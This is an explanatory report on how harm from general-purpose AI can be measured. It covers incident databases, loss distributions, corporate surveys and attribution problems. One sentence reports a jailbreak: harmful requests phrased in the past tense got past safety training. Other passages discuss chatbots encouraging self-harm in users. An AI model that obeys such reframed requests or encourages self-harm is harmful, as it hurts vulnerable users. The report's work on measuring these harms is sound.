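# Can anyone estimate how much harm general-purpose AI does, and how likely it is?

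## What it means to put a number on AI harm

General-purpose AI usually means AI models that people can use for many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots and coding agents. The harm that comes with their use ranges from a wrong answer that wastes someone's afternoon, through fraud and deaths, to catastrophes that have not happened and may never happen. Companies, governments, insurers and research groups all have reasons to want an estimate of that whole range, and a few jurisdictions now require developers to assess part of it. Researchers can measure parts of the harm, sometimes well, but the evidence so far shows no organisation with the data and methods to estimate the whole.

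Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) similarly concluded in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to guide, that systematic data on how common and how severe AI-related harms are "remains limited for most risks". This applies to ordinary crime as well as catastrophic risks. They could cite a ten-country survey in which 2.2% of respondents reported that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. But they found the prevalence of AI-enabled extortion and sabotage still unclear, partly because people and institutions that fall for a fraud often keep quiet about it. Catastrophic risks are hard to measure for a different reason. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists capability tests and expert assessments as the main evidence on them, with little real-world experience to go on.

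### What a full estimate would contain

A complete answer would be a harm distribution, which gives the probability of each amount of harm that might occur in a stated period. Its tail covers the rare, very large losses.

Filling in even the well-populated part of that list requires deciding which harm to attribute to AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country had 1,000 impersonation frauds in the last year before voice cloning became cheap and 1,300 in a later year, and that criminals used AI in 600 of the later cases. A newspaper could truthfully report 600 AI frauds, but if nothing else changed, AI added only 300. The other 300 would have happened anyway, through a forged email or a phone call from someone good at imitating voices. The 1,000 is the baseline, meaning the harm of this kind that would occur without AI, and the extra 300 is the uplift.

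Attribution is the step from 600 to 300, and it is hard because nobody can observe the later year without AI. Without AI, fraud might have fallen to 800 or risen to 1,200, which would put the uplift at 500 or 100. Real cases are harder still because, as Bengio and colleagues note, responsibility is spread across the developer of the model, the builder of the application, the firm that deploys it and the person who uses it.

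An estimate also needs a denominator. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) define exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur" and insist on specifying it before counting anything. In their example, the exposure is the number of conversations in a year in which US users seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The harm is the number of those conversations in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. Counting users instead of conversations would give a different rate from the same facts, because one person in distress may exchange thousands of messages. For most AI harms, the exposure data either do not exist or are held by companies.

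### Four numbers that answer different questions

In an invented example, an AI service handles 100 million conversations a year, and in 10,000 of them the user loses $100. The service also has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster. In a normal year, the count of harmful events is 10,000, and the rate is one in 10,000 conversations. The expected annual loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, is $11 million, with $1 million from the small failures and $10 million from the disaster. The annual probability of catastrophe is 0.1%.

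If the company releases a better model that halves the small failures, the count and the rate both fall by half, and the company could announce that its service had become twice as safe. But the expected loss falls only from $11 million to $10.5 million, because the probability of catastrophe has not changed. In 999 years out of 1,000, the accounts would show only the small losses, which are about a tenth of the expected loss or less.

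People who argue about AI harm are often using different kinds of numbers. One kind is a count, such as the number of recorded incidents, which rose from 149 in 2023 to 362 in 2025, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026). Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes together how readily people report incidents, how much AI is used, and how much harm each use does.

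*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to separate the number of AI incidents from the rate per unit of use. Its lead author works for a start-up that insures AI agents. Between 2023 and 2025, the paper's index of incidents roughly doubled each year, while its index of use grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy, and cover too short a time, to support strong conclusions, and that the index combines very different things. They also argue that the worst single losses are growing, from a refund policy that an airline's chatbot invented in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025. The number of incidents and the size of the worst losses may therefore both be rising while the rate per unit of use falls.

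*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the judgements of 272 experts, reports a 21.5% likelihood of catastrophic harm from AI with dangerous capabilities. It separately reports the severity of that risk as 3.49 out of 5. Multiplying the two figures would produce a meaningless number, because points on a five-point scale don't measure an amount of harm.

### Deaths, money and rights

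The losses discussed so far have been in dollars for simplicity. The incidents that *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* draws from the records of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, involve harms to rights and physical safety as well as to economic assets. People can compare deaths and money on one scale if they accept a price for a life, and regulators have long used such prices to compare safety rules. The price chosen can determine which outcome is worse. Take one invented year with 20 deaths and $1 billion in losses, and another with 200 deaths and $200 million in losses. The second year is worse only if a life is valued at more than about $4.4 million.

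There is no agreed price for a wrongful refusal of asylum, or for judges losing the ability to trust recordings because of deepfakes, a concern that Bengio and colleagues cite from other researchers. An analyst can invent weights for such harms, but a single total for "the cost of AI" would then depend on those weights as much as on the harm. It seems better to report each kind of harm separately, even though some readers will want one number.

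Risk standards disagree about whose losses to count. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares two definitions. ISO 31000, the general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. A chatbot that talks a customer out of a valid claim has harmed that customer, but it may not have harmed the objectives of the company that runs it.

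### A worked example of a heavy tail

Even if all harm were measured in one unit and recorded perfectly, rare but very large losses would make it hard to estimate. The Pareto law is a standard description of quantities in which a few cases are far larger than the rest. It gives the probability that a loss exceeds x times the minimum loss as x^(−α), where the exponent α sets how fast large losses become rare. The example here uses a minimum of $1,000 and an exponent of 1.2, which are illustrative figures and not estimates for AI.

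The chance that a loss exceeds $1 million, or 1,000 times the minimum, is 1,000^(−1.2), about one in 4,000. The expected loss per event is α/(α − 1) times the minimum, which comes to $6,000. Losses above $1 million account for 1,000^(−0.2), or about a quarter, of that expected loss.

Suppose a research group collects a respectable data set of 400 events. The probability that it contains at least one loss above $1 million is 1 − (1 − 0.00025)^400, or roughly 10%. Nine in ten such groups would see no loss that large, and their averages would centre on about $4,500, a quarter too low, with nothing in the data to reveal the error. The tenth group would report an average nearer $20,000 and might well discard its largest loss as an outlier. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such loss, a group would need about 12,000 events.

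A cleverer method is to fit the exponent to the many small losses and extrapolate, but the resulting estimate is still imprecise. With 400 events, the usual 95% margin of error on the exponent runs from about 1.08 to 1.32, which puts the expected loss anywhere from about $13,000 down to $4,000. The method also assumes that the law still holds beyond the range of the observations.

Real losses can have heavier tails than the example. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) examined cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that each struck at least two organisations. An event ten times larger was only five to seven times rarer, whereas it would be 16 times rarer under the example's exponent of 1.2. Their best fit corresponds to an exponent of about 0.74 in the terms used here. A Pareto law with an exponent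 of 1 or less has an infinite expected loss unless something caps the damage.

They measured an event's size by a weighted number of victims, as a stand-in for money lost. For an event 100 times larger than the largest in their data, they calculated an average wait of 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years. A lognormal curve, whose tail thins out faster, fitted about as well. AI losses need not follow the same curve as these cyber losses. But even with the thousands of claims available in cyber insurance, the estimated wait for such an extreme loss is little better than a guess at which century it will happen in.

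### Known odds and unknown odds

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. A life insurer with records on a million 40-year-olds faces risk, because it can predict quite closely how many of them will die this year, though not which ones. Whether next year's AI models will help a small group start an epidemic is uncertain in Knight's sense, because there is no set of similar years from which to calculate a frequency.

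*Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, applies Knight's idea to language models. It argues that people use these models in so many ways that nobody can identify all the harms and their probabilities in advance, so developers will at best manage the harms they have already encountered. This looks right for the full list of harms, but the odds of some individual harms can be measured. For example, the error rate of a model that summarises medical notes in one hospital is a matter of risk in Knight's sense, or could become one after a few months of checking.

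Many statisticians would reject the distinction because they treat a probability as a degree of belief, which anyone willing to bet has, even about an epidemic. They are right that people can state such probabilities, but whether a stated number deserves trust depends on whether the person giving it is well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Nobody can check this directly for events that have never occurred.

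When the odds of a harm are unknown, Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate if the highest reasonable figure is more than 100 times the lowest. They count this abstention as a finding in its own right, but readers may take the missing estimate to mean there is no risk. Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, warned in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) that conventional risk analysis encourages policymakers to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. If the distribution of losses has a heavy tail, those risks may account for much of the expected loss.

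### What makes general-purpose AI a hard case

General-purpose AI has no fixed task, which makes its failures harder to estimate than those of a lift. Ziosi and colleagues observe that most risk management standards for AI date from a time when systems were narrower. The same model drafts contracts, answers questions about chest pain and edits the code of a payment system, and each use has its own exposure, baseline and worst case. Estimates also leave out uses that nobody has thought of. Testing does not solve this problem, since small changes of wording can affect the results. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which researchers got past a model's safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

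Insurers normally estimate next year's losses from those of past years, which works when the thing they insure stays much the same, but AI models change quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task coding agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, a three-year record of losses would span nine doublings, and the systems in its oldest entries could complete only tasks about 1/500 as long as those the newest systems can. Even modest adjustments to a model can change the rate of harm. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers tuned language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, though their benchmark scores hardly differed from those of more reliable models.

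The last difficulty is that so many people use the same few models. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments, so a fault in one model can reach thousands of firms on the same day. The resulting losses are correlated because they share a cause. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of an AI failure in any year. If the failures are independent, about ten firms have one each year, and a year with more than 20 is very rare. If all 1,000 firms rely on one model that fails in one year out of 100, the expected number is still ten a year, but no firm is affected in 99 of those years and all 1,000 are affected in the other.

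An analyst who followed those firms for ten years would appear to have 10,000 observations. That is a rich data set if the firms fail independently, but if they share a model, it amounts to ten observations, with a 90% chance that none contains a failure.

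## Databases of reported AI incidents

Many of the figures on AI harm in the press come from databases of incidents, which are events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. These databases cover almost every kind of harm, from invented citations in court filings to deaths, but they depend almost entirely on what journalists choose to report.

### How an event becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive that opened in 2020. Anyone can submit an article, a court filing or a social media post, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident, an existing one or neither. The database's editorial guide defines an incident as any event in which someone alleges that an AI system played a part in harming, or nearly harming, people, property or the environment. The editors do not rule on every factual claim, so a lawsuit that blames a chatbot for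 a death can get an entry before any court has decided whether the chatbot contributed.

Mengesha and colleagues report that only 123 named people had sent in 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, when it held 1,460 incidents. They add that the database's correspondence with contributors suggests most of them submit stories they happen to read.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort incidents reported in the AIID by type of risk and to rate the severity of the harm. It adds no incidents of its own. According to *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), the model first summarises the reports, lists the harms and picks a risk category. It then rates severity on ten scales, from physical harm to loss of privacy, using only the list of harms, because commentary in the original articles had led to errors. Mylius's spot-checks suggested that the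 severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about one incident in five.

A later test shows how hard it is to determine the right rating. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified ten incidents and then settled their differences. The researchers compared eight language models' classifications with the agreed answers. On severity, several models matched those answers at least as closely as the experts had initially matched each other. But the experts' initial agreement on severity scored only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

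The models did worse at assigning incidents to the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, where four of the eight agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the human level on all five classifications. But they used the same ten incidents to improve and test the instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would do on the rest of the archive. MIT plans a larger study with incidents held back for checking.

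The OECD runs the largest of the three collections and uses language models for nearly all of the selection. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the articles come from a news service that processes more than 150,000 a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards groups that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated news. The models then classify the individual articles, and each group takes the most common label. For example, an "incident" becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a potential danger. This process reduces about 1,000 groups of articles a day to between ten and 30 incidents or hazards. The OECD gives no error rate for any of these steps.

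The monitor discloses one source of double counting. It attaches new articles to an event for only four days, so later articles are likely to become separate events. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the trend, three individual cases remained.

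At the time of the study, the monitor held 5,312 hazards and 9,218 incidents, more than six times as many incidents as the AIID. An unknown part of that difference comes from counting the same events more than once.

### What a year's count is made of

The best-known annual figures, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) takes from the AIID, are 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The annual number had stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD's monitor shows a similar rise, to a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026.

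The annual figures change after publication because the AIID's editors keep adding incidents to past years. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents they added from May to July 2026. By the dates in the list, only 56 of these happened in those three months, while 53 happened before 2026, including 41 in 2025. If the Stanford figures count incidents by the date of the event, as their revisions to earlier years suggest, this batch alone would raise the 2025 total from 362 to 403.

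The delay also varies by type of harm. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an average delay of 170 days for incidents involving autonomous vehicles and a median of one day for deepfakes since 2021. Deepfakes will therefore look more common relative to vehicle incidents in a recent year's figures than they will once the slower reports arrive.

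The number of recorded incidents also depends on what editors choose to look into. Atherton, who edits the database, noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, looked more closely at the local press and then worked backwards through earlier coverage. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people. At the same rate per person, there would have been roughly 75,000 incidents worldwide over the same period of about nine months. This figure suggests how much a search of the local press might turn up elsewhere, but it isn't an estimate of the true number, because Kosovo was going through an unusually busy run of elections. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

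The totals also do not isolate general-purpose AI. Atherton's list includes robotaxis on flooded roads, facial recognition errors and software that sets rents. It is often impossible to separate general-purpose models from everything else. Booth (2026) reported in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. When a fake investment video circulates on Facebook, the news reports name Facebook, but usually nobody knows which tool produced the video.

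The mix of reported harms has also changed. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors account for 35% of all incidents but 57% of those from 2025, and most incidents in that category are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. This could reflect a real surge in AI fraud, or journalists may have become more likely to look for it.

### Why a rising count does not show a rising rate

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass before a database counts it. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, make a record that survives and get it to a person who will report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fall within its scope. To illustrate with invented figures, if half of the events that reach each filter pass it, one event in 64 enters the database. If growing interest in AI raises that share to 60%, about one in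 21 does, and the count triples even though the harm has not changed.

Incident databases capture some harms better than others. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that news-based collections favour sudden and shocking events. A child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, notes that the databases also over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies.

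Biases of this kind would distort a trend little if they were constant, because they would affect both years alike. Mengesha and colleagues make this point in defence of comparisons over time, but there are reasons to doubt that the biases are constant. Atherton told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites research showing a similar change in aviation, where news attention per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 even as such accidents became rarer.

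The databases can also prompt news coverage. Abraham and colleagues report that an AIID blog post called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran a story based on the post, with a headline that described the fraud as industrial in scale and the post as a study. Such coverage may well lead people to submit more incidents.

Trout and colleagues suspect that journalists report a shrinking share of AI failures as AI becomes routine, and that this already outweighs the effect of greater interest. If they are right, incidents have increased faster than the number reported. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger across all types of harm.

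Autonomous vehicles allow a rare check on the AIID, because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and the total distance driven each year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AIID's vehicle incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID recorded at most four incidents in any month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Shifting one set of counts by up to six months to allow for late reporting did not produce a statistically significant correlation.

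Some mismatch was inevitable, since the AIID includes vehicle incidents outside California and journalists don't report most minor collisions. But the two series also differed in their broad pattern. The researchers used each series separately to assign every month to a phase, such as "rapid expansion", and the two sets of labels agreed barely more often than chance would predict. They also divided the AIID's incident count by the distance driven in California. The count had stayed roughly flat while the rate per mile appeared to fall, but that decline could have been due to chance.

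Chatbots have no equivalent of mileage records, so analysts have to estimate exposure from other sources. Mengesha and colleagues did this for the American self-harm conversations introduced earlier, using surveys, web traffic and OpenAI's published figures. They estimated that conversations in which people sought support rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those in which the chatbot responded harmfully rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The estimated share with a harmful response therefore fell from 60% to about 33%, while matching AIID entries rose from two to 12.

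| American self-harm conversations with chatbots | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | down by nearly half |

The estimates are rough because they assume that people use other chatbots the way they use ChatGPT, and that those chatbots respond the way ChatGPT does. Mengesha and colleagues concluded that use had grown while the rate of harm fell, but after allowing for error they put the probability of this at only 59%. Still, someone who saw only the AIID's entries would have concluded that the problem had become six times worse.

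The number of entries is also a poor measure of the amount of harm. Of the 12 entries for 2025, six were individual cases and two summarised thousands of instances each, or more, so Mengesha and colleagues' language model estimated the total number of harms behind the 12 entries at anywhere from 10,014 to 110,025. In Atherton's list, Discord's wrongful banning of more than 8,000 users counts as one entry, as does a delivery robot's crash into a Chicago bus shelter. According to an estimate that Booth cites, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, was at one point producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. At that rate, it would have produced more images in about 15 minutes than the AIID had incidents by the end of July 2026.

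### Estimating the incidents that nobody recorded

Mengesha and colleagues treat the databases as a lower bound on harm, which is reasonable for most types of event despite the duplicates. Capture-recapture, a method from ecology, might show how far the true number exceeds that bound. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, researchers catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If 30% of the second batch carry marks, the first catch was probably about 30% of the fish in the lake. Epidemiologists use the same method with overlapping lists of patients.

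Suppose, with invented figures, that one database lists 300 incidents for a given year, another lists 200, and 60 appear in both. The first database contains 60 of the second one's 200 incidents, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is:

300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000

Together, the two databases list 440 different incidents, because 60 of the 500 entries are repeats. The other 560 incidents would be missing from both.

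The calculation works only if appearing in one database makes an incident no more likely to appear in the other. Databases drawn from the same press break this condition. If 5,000 incidents happened and journalists covered 1,000 of them, two teams that picked 300 and 200 incidents at random from the news would expect to have 60 in common, and the formula would again give 1,000. That is the number of incidents in the news, and it leaves out the other 4,000, which could not have entered either database.

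The estimate could fall lower still, because both teams are more likely to record famous incidents. If this raised the overlap from 60 to 120, the formula would give only 500, half the number that journalists had covered. Poor matching would raise the estimate, to 1,500 if an analyst recognised only 40 of the 60 shared incidents, perhaps because the databases described them differently.

The existing AI incident databases are far from independent. According to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), the AIID, the OECD monitor and a third collection, AIAAIC, all gather incidents from news reports by similar methods. Stanford HAI notes that the AIID and the OECD monitor both show a sharp increase, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because both would rise if newspapers wrote more about AI.

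*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* suggests that overlapping records can help in aviation, where several authorities may record the same accident independently. AI incidents have no independent second list. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor. This would help somewhat, but journalists also cover lawsuits, so the court records would not be fully independent of news reports.

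### Why companies and governments rarely share incidents

The most useful second list would come from the companies that run AI systems, since their logs and complaints record failures that no journalist hears about. Sean McGregor, the AIID's founder, hoped from the start that companies and governments would collect and share such records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) acknowledges that eight years after he began the work, this has not happened in the way he hoped.

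His explanation for companies is mainly legal. Anyone who sues for damages under tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, has to establish a harm, and an incident record documents one. During the lawsuit, the claimant can demand the company's internal documents through a procedure called discovery. An engineer's honest account of what failed, why, and who was hurt would help the company fix its product, but it would also be valuable evidence for the claimant. The companies that understand the failures best therefore have a strong reason not to write them down.

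In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction. Plaintiffs in roughly 2,000 other lawsuits were waiting for the outcome. McGregor points to lawsuits against OpenAI and a settlement by the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide as signs that product liability law is moving in the same direction for AI.

Governments collect safety data on aircraft, medicines and consumer goods, but little on AI. McGregor argues that political support for collecting it depends on how the data would be used. Companies and the public both benefit when a government shares information about security flaws, and few object. Information about harms could make powerful companies liable, and no government has a tradition of tracking the harms of software as it tracks those of toys or drugs. He therefore suggests starting with AI security incidents. The EU and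 California require reports of only the most serious or safety-critical AI incidents.

McGregor gives an insider's explanation but does not measure how many incidents companies keep hidden because of liability. Fear of bad publicity would also keep companies quiet, so it is hard to know how much they would disclose without the legal risk. He also says that many companies already collect complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws without calling them incidents, so some of the missing data may exist in a form that outsiders cannot count.

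### The problem of attribution

Even a complete record of incidents would not show how much of each loss AI had caused. For example, one entry in Atherton's list concerns 007TG, a purportedly AI-powered platform reportedly used by scam networks linked to $75 million in proceeds.

The entry counts as one incident, just like a $13,000 voice-cloning scam in the same list. It is harder to decide how much of the money to attribute to AI. An analyst could attribute all $75 million because the scammers used the platform, or none of it because they might have succeeded without it.

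A better answer depends on the baseline, which here is the amount the networks would have taken without AI. As a hypothetical example, if they would have taken 80% of the total anyway, AI added $15 million, but if they would have taken only 10%, it added $67.5 million. Even knowing every step of a crime may not show how much AI contributed. Suppose thieves rob a cryptocurrency exchange and use AI for only one step out of ten. They might have failed without it, since a break-in can fail if one step does, or it might only have saved them a few hours.

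This uncertainty also means that the databases give no minimum for the harm that AI added, because some of the events in them would have happened anyway. They may still give a minimum number of events in which AI was involved. Apart from the $75 million, the sums in the titles of Atherton's 148 incidents add up to less than $3 million, so an estimate of financial losses based on those titles would depend almost entirely on how the analyst treated that one case.

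## Surveys and audits of companies, public bodies and universities

Organisations that use AI may know of losses that journalists never heard about. Survey firms have asked companies about such losses, auditors have examined AI use in government, and researchers have checked published papers for errors made by AI. Only the companies' answers give broad figures in money, and those figures differ so much that they can't all be measuring the same thing.

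### What companies report

Consulting firms run most of the large surveys. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025) reports an online survey of 1,993 people at all levels of organisations in 105 countries. Among those whose organisations used AI, 51% reported at least one negative consequence in the past year, and 30% reported one caused by inaccurate output. Another 29% reported none, and the remaining fifth or so did not know or thought the question did not apply.

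A year later, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reported on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people. It covered which risks companies were working to reduce, but gave no new figure for negative consequences and no figure for losses.

Another McKinsey survey, *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), found a much lower rate. People responsible for AI governance or investment answered for about 500 organisations, and only about 8% reported an AI incident. The wording probably explains much of the gap. According to Stanford HAI, this survey used the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights or legal obligations, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An invented sales figure that a colleague catches before a meeting is a negative consequence of AI, but it doesn't meet that definition.

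Two other surveys asked executives about financial losses from AI. EY (2025) surveyed 975 senior executives with some responsibility for AI at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion. Of these, 99% reported losses from AI-related risks, and 64% reported losses above $1 million. EY estimated the average loss at $4.4 million. Infosys' *Responsible Enterprise AI in the Agentic Era* reports an average loss of about $800,000 per company over two years, based on a survey of 1,500 senior executives in North America, western Europe, Australia and New Zealand.

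| Survey | Who answered | What it asked about | Share saying yes | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, mid-2025 | 1,993 people at all levels | Any negative consequence of AI in the past year | 51% of those using AI | Not given |
| McKinsey, winter 2025–26 | About 500 organisations | AI incidents, by the OECD's definition | 8% | Not given |
| EY, summer 2025 | 975 senior executives at very large companies | Financial losses from AI-related risks | 99% | $4.4 million |
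| Infosys | 1,500 senior executives | Problematic AI incidents in the past two years | 95% | $800,000 over two years |

EY's press release gives no period for the losses. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Firms Lose Average of £2.9m to AI Risk* reports that the losses of the 100 British firms in the survey occurred over the past year. If the whole sample's losses also cover one year, EY's average is 11 times Infosys's annual figure.

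Part of the difference comes from the size of the companies, and part from what each firm counted as a loss. Infosys counted lost revenue and higher costs, but left out fines, damage to reputation and data breaches. In EY's survey, the most common problems were failures to comply with AI regulations (57%) and setbacks to sustainability goals (55%). EY's *AI risk is already hitting the P&L. What do CFOs do next?*, an article for finance chiefs, also lists money and time spent on pilot projects that were never expanded. Infosys found that nearly 40% of companies' AI projects were cancelled or missed their objectives. If failed pilots count as losses from AI risk, the 99% figure for very large companies is unsurprising, but most people wouldn't call a failed pilot a harm.

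The EY and Infosys surveys cover only losses to the companies that used the AI, not losses to customers, job applicants or the public. Neither survey compares these losses with those from mistakes employees made in the same work before AI arrived.

### Whether the respondents could know

An executive can report only the failures that someone noticed, linked to AI and passed on to senior management. In EY's survey, two-thirds of companies let employees build their own AI agents, and half of those companies lacked a high level of visibility into what the employees were doing. According to EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, 12% of the companies that ban the practice say they can't tell whether employees do it anyway. Only 12% of the executives could match five AI risks to the right controls, and chief risk officers did slightly worse than average.

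Answers also vary with rank. Tinkoff and colleagues asked people how AI affected their own work, and 47% of middle managers and junior staff reported at least one strain, such as mental fatigue or too much AI output to handle, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers. These answers are about personal experience, not company losses, but they suggest that surveys of executives alone may miss problems lower down.

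Companies that watch their AI more closely may report more harm because they find more of it. Infosys found that companies with more than 25 people working on responsible AI reported 16% higher losses than those with smaller teams. It suggested that large teams oversee more projects and detect more problems. McKinsey found that the companies getting the most value from AI reported more negative consequences than others, and one of its partners offered a similar explanation. EY said Singapore's high rates of reported bias and false output were partly due to companies there being especially vigilant.

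By contrast, EY found that companies with a defined set of responsible AI principles had experienced 30% fewer risks. Infosys found that costs per incident were 39% lower at the companies with the best practices, though only 25 of its 1,500 companies qualified. Better management may well prevent losses, but a company may also report no losses because it doesn't know what its systems are doing. These surveys can't separate the two effects.

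Memory adds further errors. People forget small losses and tend to remember large ones as more recent than they were, so they can include a costly failure from three years ago in an answer about the past two. Few companies record losses caused by AI separately, so executives can rarely look up the figure instead. The cost of a chatbot's wrong answer is usually spread over staff time, refunds and lost sales, and someone has to decide how much of each to attribute to the chatbot.

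Incentives could push reported losses down or up. Legal risk discourages companies from recording incidents, which leaves executives with less to report. Even in an anonymous survey like EY's, some may hesitate to admit a failure they were responsible for. But people in charge of AI governance also have a reason to emphasize the losses that occur without it. On average, Infosys's respondents wanted 30% more funding for responsible AI. EY and Infosys both sell services that help companies manage AI, so a high loss figure is good for their business. The figures may still be accurate, but these incentives are a reason to examine closely what they include.

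Infosys's results are hard to reconcile. Of the executives whose companies had suffered damage, 39% called it severe or extremely severe, which Infosys defines as threatening the company's existence. Yet the average financial loss was about 8% of what the companies spent on AI. Damage to reputation may account for some of the severe ratings, but it is hard to believe that AI incidents endangered more than a third of these companies.

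### Why the averages cannot be multiplied up to an economy

The 1,500 companies in Infosys's sample had lost between $750 million and $1.5 billion over two years. Infosys extrapolated from this to a cost of $1.4 billion to $2.9 billion a year for all businesses worldwide. On those figures, the companies in the sample would account for about a quarter of all such losses in the world. EY's estimate for its 975 respondents alone is $4.3 billion, well above Infosys's highest worldwide figure.

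Neither sample represents businesses in general. Companies use AI very differently, from a corner shop that writes its menus with a chatbot to a bank with thousands of AI projects. Tinkoff and colleagues weight responses by each country's share of world GDP. This corrects for having too many respondents from one country, but not for differences between the companies that chose to answer and those that didn't.

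Who chooses to answer can affect the result more than anything else in the survey. In an invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 companies had a serious AI loss last year. If 20% of those companies answer but only 5% of the others do, the researchers get 200 replies that report a loss and 450 that don't, and conclude that 31% of companies had one. If embarrassment reverses the two response rates, they get 50 and 1,800, and the apparent share is under 3%. The true share is 10% in both cases, and more replies at the same response rates would make the researchers more confident without correcting the error.

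A few very large answers can also change an average loss substantially. EY reports losses in bands, such as more than $1 million and more than $10 million. Survey firms often ask people to choose a band because few know the exact amount, but the top band has no upper limit. In an invented example, 36 of 100 companies lost about $500,000 each, 54 lost about $5.5 million each, and ten chose "more than $10 million". The average for the 100 companies is about $5.2 million if an analyst assumes that those ten lost $20 million each, and about $8.2 million if the analyst assumes $50 million each.

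Adding up companies' reported losses could exaggerate the cost to the economy. A fine is a loss to the company but income to the government, and a sale lost because of a bad chatbot may go to a competitor. If a software supplier compensates a client for an AI failure, both may report the same loss. The total could also leave out all the harm to people outside the companies.

Small numbers limit what the surveys can show about trends. Stanford HAI reports that among organisations with AI incidents, the share that had three to five rose from 30% to 50% in a year. But that group was only about 40 organisations (8% of about 500), so even with a perfectly random sample, the margin of error on the 50% would be roughly 15 percentage points either way.

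Surveys of past losses also provide almost no information about rare, extreme losses, because even a perfect survey of 1,500 companies yields only two years of data on failures that would hit them all at once.

### Public bodies list their uses of AI

Some governments require their departments to publish lists of their AI uses, but few companies publish such lists voluntarily. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed the American lists in December 2023. Twenty of 23 agencies had reported about 1,200 current or planned uses, but only five had given complete information about every use. In July 2025 the office reported that generative AI uses at 11 agencies had risen from 32 to 282 in a year.

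These counts of uses don't show how often a system made a mistake or who suffered from it. They are also a poor measure of exposure, because a trial with a dozen staff and a chatbot that answers the public all day can each count as one entry.

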